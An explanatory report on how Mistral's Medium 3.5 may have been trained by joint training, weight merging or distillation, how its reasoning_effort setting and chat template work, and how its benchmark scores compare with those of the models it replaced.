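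## How can one set of weights be trained to do three jobs?

Mistral has not published a training recipe for Medium 3.5, but other developers have described in detail the three methods it might have used: training one model on all three jobs together, merging the weights of several specialist models, and training one model to imitate the specialists. Developers often combine these methods.

### What Mistral has disclosed

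NVIDIA discloses only that Medium 3.5's training data consists of images and text. It also lists the collection of Small 4's training data as undisclosed. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that assesses how transparent AI developers are, found that Mistral gives no information about its training data and says so plainly.

Between the launch and 24 August, Mistral published blog posts on document scanning, robot navigation, computer-checked proofs and physics, but none with a title about how it trained Medium 3.5. On its governance page, Mistral classes Medium 3.0 as a "Base Model", 3.1 as an "Update" and 3.5 as a "Model Version". The labels may mean that 3.5 was a bigger change than 3.1, but they don't show whether Mistral started from Medium 3's weights or from scratch.

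European law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* for the smallest Ministral 3 model lists Mistral Small 3.1 under "model dependencies" but gives only the name. The Ministral 3 paper explains that the team removed parts of Small 3.1 and trained the smaller network that remained to imitate the original. A similar entry for Medium 3.5 could therefore identify a parent model without revealing what Mistral did with it.

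Mistral has said more about Large 4. On 6 October 2026, it promised to share details of that model's post-training as it prepared to release the weights. It released them on 29 October. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, credited the improvement since the preview to three more weeks of reinforcement learning. In that time, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customer feedback guided the extra training.

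The fullest account is Journal du Net's interview with Stock and Guillaume Lample, *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Mistral built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, isolated environments in which the model practises math, programming and finding security flaws. The company says it relied on distillation much less than its competitors. Stock said that Mistral has proprietary techniques that others lack, which gives it a reason not to publish everything.

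These remarks are weak evidence about Medium 3.5. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch and released it six months later, and neither Stock nor Lample explained how its training for chat, reasoning and coding fitted together. Magistral Small and the Ministral 3 models both learned partly by imitation, so the comment about distillation doesn't show that Mistral avoids it. Lample's remark in March is more relevant. He said that separate teams develop capabilities and later merge them into the main model, which suggests that specialists came first but doesn't explain how Mistral combined them.

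### Joint training on mixed data

The most direct method is to collect examples of every job and train a single model on all of them, but the examples conflict. A chat model asked for 17 × 24 should reply "408", while a reasoning model should first work out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. If half the examples show each behavior, and nothing in the prompt tells them apart, the model will learn to do each about half the time.

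Yang, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) solved this with a flag in the prompt. Their *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After pretraining, they trained the largest models in four stages:

1. The model imitated worked solutions with long chains of thought.
2. It practised on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, using GRPO, the algorithm that Mistral adapted for Magistral.
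3. It trained on a mixture of examples with and without thinking traces, a stage the team called "thinking mode fusion".
4. It went through reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task, such as following instructions and using tools.

In the third stage, a short flag in the user's message set whether the model should think before answering. The example answer began with a thinking trace if the flag turned thinking on and an empty trace section if it turned thinking off, so both kinds of example had the same layout. The team left the flag out of some thinking examples, which made thinking the default. They also put several flags at random places in longer conversations, and the example answers followed the most recent one.

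In general form, this kind of training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{k}p_k\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,m,y)\sim D_k}\left[\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of examples for job $k$, such as chat or coding, and $p_k$ is that job's share of the mixture. Each example has a prompt $x$, a flag $m$ and an answer $y$. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer's next token, given everything before it. Training raises these probabilities. Because the flag is part of the input, the model can learn a different answer to the same question for each flag value.

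The developer has to choose the shares $p_k$, and the right choice isn't obvious. Suppose half of the examples contain a direct answer of 300 tokens, and the other half contain the same answer after a trace of 6,000 tokens. The thinking examples hold 95% of the tokens in the traces and answers. Unless the developer corrects for length, direct answers will have little influence on the weights.

Another risk is that the model forgets how to solve hard problems, because the fusion stage changes the same weights that had just been trained for that skill. To protect it, Yang and colleagues had the model from the second stage write the thinking examples and kept its good answers, so that part of the mixture trained the model to keep doing what it already did.

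This mostly worked. The table gives scores, in percent, for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with 32 billion parameters. The first four rows show scores with thinking on. The last row measures how reliably the model switched modes in response to the flag.

| Test | After reasoning training | After fusion | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
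| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Tool use, internal test | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Obeying the flag, internal test | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |

The model became much better at following instructions and using tools, but slightly worse at the hardest math and programming. Yang and colleagues suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened its specialised skills, but accepted the loss for versatility. Alibaba later returned to separate models. The last row also shows that after fusion alone, the model used the wrong mode about one time in nine. The switch became more reliable after reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following it.

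Joint training requires good data for all the jobs at the same time. It is also awkward for a company with several teams, because when one team improves its data, the company has to repeat at least part of the shared training and test every skill again. The advantage is that training adjusts the weights for all the jobs together. If coding examples push a weight up and chat examples push it down, training can move it to a value in between and adjust other weights to compensate.

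Mistral could have used joint training for Medium 3.5. The model's prompt format is consistent with this. The documentation for Axolotl, an open-source training tool, tells developers who want to train Medium 3.5 further to label their data with a `reasoning_effort` value and include thinking traces in the answers. But a model made by merging or distillation would also have to learn what the setting means, so the prompt format doesn't identify the method. Joint training leaves no distinctive mark in the weights. At most, a user might notice occasional slips, such as a long deliberation after asking for a direct answer, and those can have other causes.

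### Merging the weights of specialists

With weight merging, the developer finishes the specialists first and combines them afterwards. The equal average of two specialists is the simplest case. Ilharco, Ribeiro, Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, put the idea in a more general form:

$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the list of all the weights in the base model, and $\theta_i$ is the same list for specialist $i$. The difference $\theta_i-\theta_0$, called a task vector, shows how far and in which direction training moved each weight. The developer chooses the numbers $\lambda_i$, which set how much of each task vector to add to the base weights.

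Suppose a model has only two weights. Reasoning training and coding training both raise the first, but they move the second in opposite directions.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning specialist | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Coding specialist | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning task vector | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Coding task vector | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Merged, both λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.05 |
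| Merged, both λ = 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With both λ at 0.5, the first weight ends up halfway between the specialists, which probably suits both. The second is almost back at its base value of 2.0, so the merged model has lost nearly all of what either specialist learned there. With both λ at 1, the second weight still barely moves, and the first goes past the value either specialist reached. The developer could favor reasoning at coding's expense by setting λ to 0.8 for reasoning and 0.3 for coding, which gives weights of 1.5 and 2.33. Researchers call this kind of conflict between specialists interference.

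It matters more when the specialists' weight changes conflict more often. Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on eight image-recognition tasks. Models merged from two specialists kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, while the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, so the changes overlapped little, which helps explain why simple addition works as well as it does.

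Yadav, Tam, Choshen and colleagues tried to reduce this conflict in *TIES-Merging* (2023). They discard the smallest changes, choose the direction with the larger total for each weight, and average only the changes in that direction. In the example above, the second weight would go up because +0.6 outweighs −0.5, and the merged model would take the reasoning specialist's value of 2.6. This avoids a useless compromise, but the merged model loses the coding specialist's change to that weight.

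Cohere, a Canadian company, used merging in a commercial model not much smaller than Medium 3.5. *Command A* (2025), its technical report, describes a model with 111 billion parameters that Cohere built in these steps:

1. It trained a general instruct model.
2. It trained six specialists from that model, for areas such as code, math, safety and answering questions from documents.
3. It merged the six into one model.
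4. It trained six new specialists from the merged model, this time with reinforcement learning.
5. It merged those six as well.
6. It trained the result further, in what it called a polishing phase.

Cohere found that merging kept most of what the specialists had learned, with an average loss of about 2%. The polishing phase was meant to repair flaws that merging introduced and to bring the model's answers closer to what people prefer. Merging doesn't guarantee a pleasant conversational style, which matters for a model that runs a chat assistant.

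Merging suits a company organised the way Lample described, because each team can work at its own pace and making a new combination takes only arithmetic. Testing the combinations takes far longer, and each specialist needs its own training run. NVIDIA validated a recipe for fine-tuning Medium 3.5 on 64 data-center GPUs, which gives an idea of how much hardware it can take to train a single copy further.

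The specialists need a common ancestor as well as the same layout. A network's internal units have no fixed order, so two models trained separately can learn the same feature in different places. Averaging them mixes unrelated weights, and the merged model usually loses what both had learned. Magistral Medium and Medium 3.1 both belong to Medium 3's family, so Mistral could plausibly have merged those two. Mistral hasn't disclosed Devstral 2's origin, so it's unclear whether that model could have been added. Mistral might also have trained fresh specialists from a new base model and merged those. In that case, Medium 3.5 wouldn't descend from any of the three products it replaced.

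Of the three methods, merging can leave the clearest trace. Someone who has the base model and all the specialists can check whether a single set of λ values explains every weight. In the example, the merged weights 1.5 and 2.05 give λ = 0.5 for each specialist. Two weights aren't enough evidence of a merge, because two λ values can almost always be chosen to fit them. But if the same λ values also predicted billions of other weights, the match could not be a coincidence. Further training after the merge, like Cohere's polishing phase, makes the fit less exact.

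### Distilling specialists into one model

A developer can also train specialist models and use them as teachers for a single student. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes specialists for six areas: math, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek trained them from the same base checkpoint with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Every area covered both thinking and direct answers, and different models wrote the training examples for the two modes.

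The specialists then generated the training data for the final model. The joint training formula above still applies, with the specialists as the source of the answers $y$. DeepSeek found that the final model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap. It ran this last stage on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together. Training on them one after another risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. DeepSeek's post-training was expensive, with a budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

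Learning from finished examples has a weakness. The student sees only situations that its teachers got into. If a coding teacher always opens the right file, the student never learns what to do after opening the wrong one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and a teacher grades them token by token. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, used several teachers in this way for a model with 309 billion parameters, and described the method in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). In simplified form, training makes this quantity as large as possible:

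$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{T(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

The student $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. $T(x)$ is the teacher for that kind of prompt, perhaps the math specialist for an equation and the coding specialist for a bug. For each token in $y$, the formula compares the teacher's probability with the student's.

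Suppose the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.20 and the teacher would have given 0.60. The logarithm of 0.60/0.20 is about +1.1, so training makes the token more likely. If the student had given another token 0.50 and the teacher only 0.05, the logarithm is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. When student and teacher agree, the logarithm is zero and no correction is needed. The best possible total is also zero, which the student reaches only by matching its teachers everywhere.

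GRPO, by comparison, gives one score to a whole answer, however long. A teacher model scores every token, which provides much more information and can save a great deal of computation. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-8B, a small model. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the teacher, but a company that already has specialist models has already done that training.

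Pure imitation doesn't train the student to outperform its teachers, so Xiaomi combined the teachers' grades with a reward for results. Its student came within about a point of the best teacher on both AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that one model could retain most of the math and coding specialists' abilities.

Distillation doesn't require the teachers and student to have the same architecture. Mistral could have used it to transfer skills from Magistral Medium or Devstral 2 even if Medium 3.5 was built from a different base model. Comparing probabilities token by token is easiest when the models divide text into the same tokens, but a student can learn from its teachers' written answers even when they don't.

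The method can fail in several ways. A student may copy its teachers' mistakes along with their skills. The developer has to choose how many prompts go to each teacher, so the data proportions matter as much as they do in joint training. Some prompts fall within more than one teacher's specialty. A beginner who asks why a program crashes needs both correct code and a friendly explanation, and a teacher trained only for agentic coding might give poor guidance on the explanation.

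A distilled model may resemble its teachers in the phrases it often uses, its typical errors or the way it lays out an answer. Such a resemblance is at best suggestive of distillation, because Mistral could also have produced it by reusing the older models' training data. When specialist models generate the examples, distillation is a form of joint training, and the finished weights don't record where the data came from.

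### What the published weights could reveal

Many training paths can lead to models that behave alike. Mistral AI's Hugging Face page for Medium 3.5 lists one "merge", which is a model someone else made from Medium 3.5, so the listing doesn't show how Medium 3.5 itself was made.

NVIDIA says Medium 3.5 has "the same text backbone" as Devstral 2. Both have 88 layers and internally represent each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. Mistral published both checkpoints, so anyone with enough storage can compare the matching parts weight by weight, which could help show how Medium 3.5 was trained.

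The shared layout doesn't prove that the models share any training. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, also has 88 layers and the same internal width. Mistral may have built all three models from one ancestor, or just reused a design it knew how to train and run. The settings files aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but comparing the weights could be.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. Every model begins training with random weights, and traces of them survive even long training. The researchers tested 210 pairs made from 21 open models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. A second version of the test also works when the models' layouts differ or someone has tried to disguise the relationship, and it can detect individual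 parts that one model took from another.

If such a test found no relationship between Medium 3.5 and Devstral 2, Mistral could not have made the language part of Medium 3.5 by averaging Devstral 2 with other models. It could still have merged other specialists, or used Devstral 2 as a teacher. If the test found a relationship, Mistral might have continued training from Devstral 2, merged it with a related model, or built both models from the same base. All three methods can start from an older checkpoint, so a shared origin alone wouldn't show which one Mistral used.

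An outsider would need the base model and the other specialists to test directly for merging. Mistral never published the weights of Medium 3.1 or Magistral Medium, and the Devstral 2 checkpoint is a finished instruct model, not the base it came from. Without the missing weights, nobody outside the company can calculate the task vectors or solve for the λ values.

A further difficulty is that Mistral published most of Medium 3.5's weights in FP8, an 8-bit format that can store only a limited set of values. Between 0.5 and 1, these values are 0.0625 apart. Leaving aside the scaling factors that accompany the weights, if two specialists' weights averaged 0.515, the result would be stored as 0.50, the same as a base weight of 0.50 that had never changed. A test for shared ancestry still works because it uses billions of weights at once. Rounding is a much bigger problem when trying to distinguish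 a merge followed by a little further training from ordinary training, because the differences that would help are small.

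## How does the reasoning setting work?

Developers control Medium 3.5's reasoning with one request parameter, `reasoning_effort`. It changes a few tokens in the prompt, while the model and its weights stay the same. Mistral trained the model to respond to those tokens by either answering at once or writing a thinking trace first.

### From the request to the prompt

Mistral AI's documentation page *Reasoning* uses a puzzle about four siblings as its example. The first sister is 4. Next year, the second sister will be twice as old as the first. The third sister is two years older than the second and half the age of her older brother, John. The task is to work out John's age.

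A developer sends the puzzle to Mistral's servers in a request that names the model, lists the messages (here only one) and sets `reasoning_effort` to "none" or "high". The model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, so a small program called the chat template first converts the request into one, adding special tokens to mark where each part begins and ends. Mistral's early templates, which Mistral AI's *Tokenization* reproduces, added little more than a marker at the start, a pair around each user message and one at the end of each answer.

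Newer templates also have a section for settings. A copy of Small 4's template, which the Hugging Face user yujiepan uploaded as *mistral-small-4 / chat_template.jinja*, arranges the prompt in this order:

1. A marker for the start of the sequence.
2. The system prompt, if there is one.
3. Descriptions of any tools the model may use.
4. The settings, written as `{"reasoning_effort": "high"}` between two markers of their own.
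5. The user's first message, followed by the rest of the conversation.

If the request omits the parameter, the template writes "none". It stops with an error if the value is anything other than "none" or "high".

Medium 3.5 has its own template file but appears to treat the setting the same way as Small 4. Axolotl's documentation describes the same switch for both models, with "none" as the default. vLLM's *mistralai/Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, a guide to running the model, confirms that the template rejects other values. Mistral's library for preparing prompts also handles `reasoning_effort` separately from the system prompt and the messages, according to Mistral AI's *mistral_common.protocol.instruct.request*. The library supports the setting only from version 15 of the tokenizer, the component that converts text into tokens. Releasebot's *Mistral Common Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records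 that Mistral added that version on 13 March 2026, three days before it released Small 4.

In this layout, the setting appears once, above the whole conversation. If a developer uses "none" for five turns and "high" for the sixth, the template rebuilds the prompt with "high" at the top, before the five answers the model wrote under "none". Mistral's layout avoids the conflicting flags that could build up in a Qwen3 conversation, but changing the setting so early in the prompt limits how much stored computation the provider can reuse.

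Other software can change the default before the request reaches the template. LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, sets Small 4 to "high" unless the user changes it. Mistral AI's sample configuration for running Medium 3.5 locally with Vibe also uses "high". Developers who care which mode they get are therefore safer setting the parameter explicitly.

### What the model writes

The model continues the prompt one token at a time. With "high", it normally writes a marker that opens the thinking trace, then the trace, a second marker that closes it, and finally the answer. For the puzzle, the model might work out in the trace that the first sister will be 5 next year, so the second will be 10 and is 9 now. The third sister is then 11, and John is 22. When the model starts its answer, these intermediate numbers are already part of the text it is continuing.

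With "none", the model starts with the answer. It must either reach 22 without writing down the steps or include them in the answer, which it can still do if the user asks.

The same weights $\theta$ produce both responses to the question $x$. In both modes, the model computes $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})$ for each new token, in the notation of the training formulas. At first, only the setting $m$ differs. The text already written, $y_{<t}$, also differs once the model opens a trace in one mode and not in the other. SGLang, a program for running language models on a server, lets developers change the setting between requests without a restart.

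Medium 3.5 is a dense model, so it uses the same parameters for each token in either mode. "High" takes more computation mainly because the model writes more tokens. To a lesser extent, each new token also takes more computation as the text gets longer.

Mistral writes in its documentation that with "none" the model "thinks minimally" and the response leaves out the thinking chunk. This could mean that the model writes a short trace that Mistral hides, or no trace at all. The model card supports the second reading, because it describes "none" as not using reasoning.

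With reasoning off, Small 4 begins its answers after about 1.6 seconds, which also leaves little time to generate a hidden trace. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 3.21 seconds for Mistral Large 3, an instruct model. Anyone who runs Medium 3.5 on their own hardware can check for a hidden trace directly, since a sample program on the model card prints the complete output with its markers.

### How software separates the trace from the answer

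The model's output is still one sequence of tokens, so another program, a parser, has to divide it. vLLM, another open-source program for running language models, includes a parser for Mistral's models that looks for the two markers:

| Markers in the output | What the parser returns as the trace | What it returns as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, then closing | The text between them | The rest |
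| Neither | Nothing | The whole output |
| Opening only | Everything after the marker | Anything before it, normally nothing |
| Closing only | Nothing | The whole output without the marker |

The third case can easily occur. According to Mistral AI's API reference, `max_tokens` limits the whole output, including the trace. If a developer sets it to 2,000 and the trace would have taken 4,000 tokens, the model stops partway through the trace, and the developer receives 2,000 tokens of reasoning and no answer.

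The parser doesn't use the value of `reasoning_effort` to identify reasoning. If the model deliberated despite "none" and wrote no opening marker, the deliberation would appear in the answer. Setting the value to "high" doesn't strictly guarantee a trace either. On 29 April, the day Medium 3.5 came out, Mistral added a grammar to its library that restricts which tokens a model can write next, so that its traces have a valid form. A comment in vLLM's parser describes the trace as optional in the grammar, so a model can skip it and still produce valid output.

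Developers receive the result in different forms depending on the setting and on the software they use:

| Software | With "none" | With "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's API | A plain string | A list with a thinking chunk and a text chunk |
| vLLM | The answer in `content` | The trace in `reasoning`, the answer in `content` |
| SGLang | The answer in `content` | The trace in `reasoning_content`, the answer in `content` |

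Code that expects Mistral's API to return a string will work with "none" but may fail, or show the user raw data, when someone switches to "high". Mistral's sample code therefore checks the response's format before printing anything.

When streaming, the server sends the response piece by piece as the model writes it. With "high", a program has to handle both lists and plain strings within a single streamed response. The first pieces are lists containing parts of the trace. One piece then contains both the end of the trace and the start of the answer, and the remaining pieces are plain strings.

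### Sampling settings for each mode

Temperature is one of the sampling settings, which control how software picks each token from the probabilities that the model calculates. On Medium 3.5's model card, Mistral AI recommends the same temperatures as for Small 4 and also gives values for top-p, another sampling setting:

| Setting | "none" | "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 0.7, depending on the task | 0.7 |
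| Top-p | 1, or unset | 0.95 |

If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, a temperature of $T$ changes it to:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. At 0.1, the value Mistral's sample programs use when the reasoning setting is "none", the first token rises to 99.9%, so the model will give nearly the same answer each time. At 0, the model always takes the most likely token.

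Top-p removes the least likely tokens. The software adds up the probabilities from the highest down and keeps only the tokens needed to reach the top-p value. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, it keeps the first two tokens in the example, which have a combined probability of about 96%. With a top-p of 1, it keeps all four.

Mistral doesn't explain why it recommends a lower top-p for "high", but the length of the traces is a plausible reason. If very unlikely tokens have a combined chance of 1% at each step, about four will appear in an answer of 400 tokens and about 40 in a trace of 4,000. Any of them could send the reasoning in a bad direction.

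The sample programs use ordinary code to change the temperature and top-p along with `reasoning_effort`. The template changes only the prompt, so developers who build requests by hand have to change the temperature and top-p themselves.

### Keeping earlier traces in a conversation

A model doesn't store its previous answers, so for each new turn the chat template has to build a prompt that contains the conversation so far. A developer who manages the history can send back each earlier response in full or delete the reasoning trace and keep only the answer.

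Mistral's documentation warns developers not to delete the reasoning trace from earlier turns: "Dropping the reasoning trace across turns degrades model performance." Mistral acknowledges that shorter histories save tokens but calls the loss of quality significant, without giving measurements. The sample code uses Large 4, although Mistral doesn't limit the advice to that model. When a developer sends the full response back, Small 4's template puts each earlier trace between its markers again, just before the answer it led to.

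One likely reason for the loss is that an answer often leaves out information the model needs later. A coding agent might consider two fixes, find that the first would break another part of the program, and apply the second. If its answer mentions only the second fix and the trace is deleted, the agent may try the first on the next turn. Deleting traces also creates an odd prompt in which the setting is "high" but every earlier answer looks like a direct one. Training may have included few conversations like that.

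This is stricter than Mistral's original advice for Magistral. *Magistral Small 2506*, Mistral AI's model card for the first small version, says developers can keep the traces or only the final answers, depending on their use case.

### What 4,000 thinking tokens add

The following numbers are illustrative. A user asks a 100-token question and gets a 400-token answer in both modes, but with "high" the model first writes a 4,000-token reasoning trace. The times assume 145 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Medium 3.5, and leave out the short delay before the model starts writing.

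| | "none" | "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 400 | 4,400 |
| Time before the answer begins | 0 seconds | 27.6 seconds |
| Time until the answer is complete | 2.8 seconds | 30.3 seconds |
| Context used after ten such turns, traces kept | 5,000 tokens | 45,000 tokens |
| Context used after ten such turns, traces deleted | 5,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |

Output and completion time both rise 11-fold. The assumed trace is realistic for demanding questions. Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of about 25 seconds before Medium 3.5's answer began, long enough to generate roughly 3,600 tokens at this speed. An easy question may need a much shorter trace.

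The context figures are totals for everything in the conversation. Each turn adds 100 + 400 = 500 tokens with "none" and 100 + 4,000 + 400 = 4,500 with "high". After ten turns, the conversation fills about 2% of Medium 3.5's context window with "none" and 17% with "high". At the same rate, the window has room for 524 complete turns with "none" and 58 with "high", not counting the system prompt and tool descriptions.

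Mistral's sample configuration for Vibe sets the program to compact, or shorten, the history at 168,000 tokens. The "high" conversation would pass that point in its 38th turn, while the "none" conversation would take 336 turns to reach it. A coding agent could reach it sooner in either mode, because the files it opens and the test results it reads also add tokens.

Deleting the traces would bring the ten-turn history back to 5,000 tokens, but Mistral advises against it. Deleting them also wouldn't shorten the wait for any single answer, since the model has to write each trace before anyone can delete it.

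### How Magistral's interface differed

Magistral had no equivalent of "none". Mistral AI's *Native*, the documentation for its dedicated reasoning models, describes reasoning as always active. A developer who wanted a quick, direct answer had to send the request to another model.

Magistral also relied on its own system prompt. The default prompt required the model to draft its thoughts first and to use the same language as the question. It showed the layout to follow, with one placeholder for the thoughts and another for a "self-contained response".

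A parameter called `prompt_mode` controlled this prompt. Setting it to "reasoning" explicitly requested the default prompt, and setting it to null left the prompt out. The name is misleading, because null did not turn reasoning off. Magistral was trained to write a reasoning trace, and the prompt only helped it write a better one.

Under this arrangement, a developer's own system prompt replaced Mistral's, so a company that told Magistral to act as a tax assistant would lose the reasoning instructions unless it copied them into its prompt. With Medium 3.5, the company can write any system prompt and the reasoning setting stays in its separate section. Medium 3.5 has a default system prompt, but SGLang's description of it mentions only the model's identity, the date and advice on using tools.

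The first version of Magistral put its reasoning traces between tags made of ordinary text, so software could confuse a real tag with the same characters in a user's message or a document. Later versions used reserved special tokens, as Medium 3.5 does. In Mistral AI's *mistral_common.integrations.chat_templates.template_generator*, the template has text tags in version 11, special tokens from version 13 and the reasoning setting from version 15. Version 15 also stopped accepting thinking chunks in the system prompt, so developers can't reuse Magistral's default prompt in its original form.

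### What the setting can't do

Medium 3.5 has no reasoning level between "none" and "high", whereas Large 4 later accepted "low", "medium" and "high". Developers who find direct answers too error-prone and full reasoning traces too slow have no intermediate setting to use on Medium 3.5.

The setting has no token budget either. With "high", the length of the trace depends on the question and the model's training, and the developer can't request a trace of about 1,000 tokens. The `max_tokens` limit is a poor substitute because the software stops the output at the limit, even if the answer hasn't begun. Small 4's template doesn't include the limit in the prompt, so the model can't shorten its reasoning to fit.

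The caller, not the model, sets the mode, and the setting is already in the prompt when the model starts writing. If a developer asks for a difficult proof but forgets the parameter, the template defaults to "none". The model will normally write a trace even before replying to a greeting if an application sends every message with "high".

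## Is the merged model as good as the models it replaced?

Medium 3.5 scores higher than its predecessors in most published comparisons, with the largest gains in using tools and following instructions. Its lead over Devstral 2 at fixing software is smaller in independent testing than in Mistral's own, and it barely beats Magistral on science questions. Nearly all of these results come from its reasoning mode, so there is little evidence on whether its answers without reasoning are better than Medium 3.1's.

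### Fixing software: Medium 3.5 and Devstral 2

Mistral AI claims on the model card that Medium 3.5 beats Devstral "across all benchmarks". In the launch post, it names one test on which Medium 3.5 beat Devstral 2, SWE-bench Verified. Medium 3.5 scored 77.6% on that test, and Mistral AI had reported 72.2% for Devstral 2 in December.

Medium 3.5 solved 388 of the test's 500 real software problems, and Devstral 2 solved 361. To solve a problem, a model has to repair existing code so that the project's tests pass. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the new code is easy to maintain or whether the model can design a program from scratch.

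Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, also measured 62.8% for Devstral 2 (Vals AI, *Devstral 2*, 2025) and 66.4% for Medium 3.5 with reasoning set to "high".

| Tester | Devstral 2 | Medium 3.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 72.2% | 77.6% | 5.4 points |
| Vals AI | 62.8% | 66.4% | 3.6 points |

Vals AI's difference could easily be chance. The standard errors of its two scores are 2.16 and 2.11 points, so the standard error of the difference is:

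$$\sqrt{2.16^2+2.11^2}\approx 3.0$$

If the two models were equally good, a gap of 3.6 points or more would still appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. Mistral's gap is about two standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation, though still possible. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both models faced the same 500 problems, so comparing them problem by problem would give a clearer answer.

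Each model also scored 9 to 11 points lower in Vals AI's tests than in Mistral's. On average, that gap is roughly twice the gap between the models. The most likely reason for the lower Vals AI scores is that the two companies used different scaffolds.

Mistral also published a chart of agentic tests, which The Decoder reproduced. Besides SWE-bench Verified, it covers BrowseComp, in which a model searches the web for hard-to-find facts, and four τ³ tests, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a telecom company, an airline, a shop or a bank. Medium 3.5 scored 91.4% on the telecom test but trailed Claude badly in banking. The chart compares Medium 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.5, but not with Devstral 2, so it doesn't support the claim about "all benchmarks".

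### The four models on the same tests

Mistral gave no scores for Magistral Medium 1.2 or Medium 3.1 in the text of its launch post or model card. In the card, it says users should expect better results in chat, reasoning and coding than from its earlier models. But for instruction following and math, it describes comparisons only with other companies' models.

Artificial Analysis ran the older models and Medium 3.5 through many of the same tests. Two directories of AI models, Design for Online and LLMBase, republished the results, and Opper's *Devstral 2* lists rounded scores for the coding model. All scores below are percentages except the two indexes, which combine several tests. Medium 3.5 was tested with reasoning on.

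| Test | Medium 3.1 | Magistral Medium 1.2 | Devstral 2 | Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 58.8 | 73.9 | 59 | 74.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.4 | 9.6 | 4 | 12.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | – | 39.2 | 33 | 39.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | – | 12.9 | 19 | 33.3 |
| τ²-bench (customer service with tools) | – | 52.0 | 25 | 94.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 43.0 | 38 | 68.8 |
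| AA-LCR (long documents) | – | 51.3 | 32 | 61 |
| Coding index | 18.3 | 21.7 | 23.7 | 35.4 |
| Agentic index | 25.6 | 32.5 | – | 63.8 |

Medium 3.5 is only slightly better at answering difficult questions than Magistral Medium 1.2, which came out more than seven months earlier. The two are practically level on SciCode and on GPQA Diamond, where the 0.9-point gap amounts to about two of the 198 questions. Medium 3.5 scored 3.2 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, but both models got most of it wrong.

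The other gains are much larger. Medium 3.5 scored 26 points higher than Magistral on following instructions and 42 points higher on customer service. Magistral had been weak at both, and the original version's training had done little to improve them.

The table has no result for competition math, Magistral's greatest strength. Artificial Analysis measured 82% for Magistral on AIME 2025, but its results for Medium 3.5 don't include that test. A company that used Magistral mainly for math therefore can't tell from public scores whether Medium 3.5 is better.

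Medium 3.5's coding advantage is clearer on Terminal-Bench Hard than on SWE-bench Verified. It completed a third of the Terminal-Bench Hard tasks, while Devstral 2 completed about a fifth. Design for Online lists Devstral 2's coding index as 23.7. The index fits an average that counts Terminal-Bench Hard twice and SciCode once, which gives Medium 3.5 a score of (2 × 33.3 + 39.6) / 3 = 35.4. Devstral 2 had the highest coding index of the three older models, and Medium 3.5 scored nearly 12 points higher.

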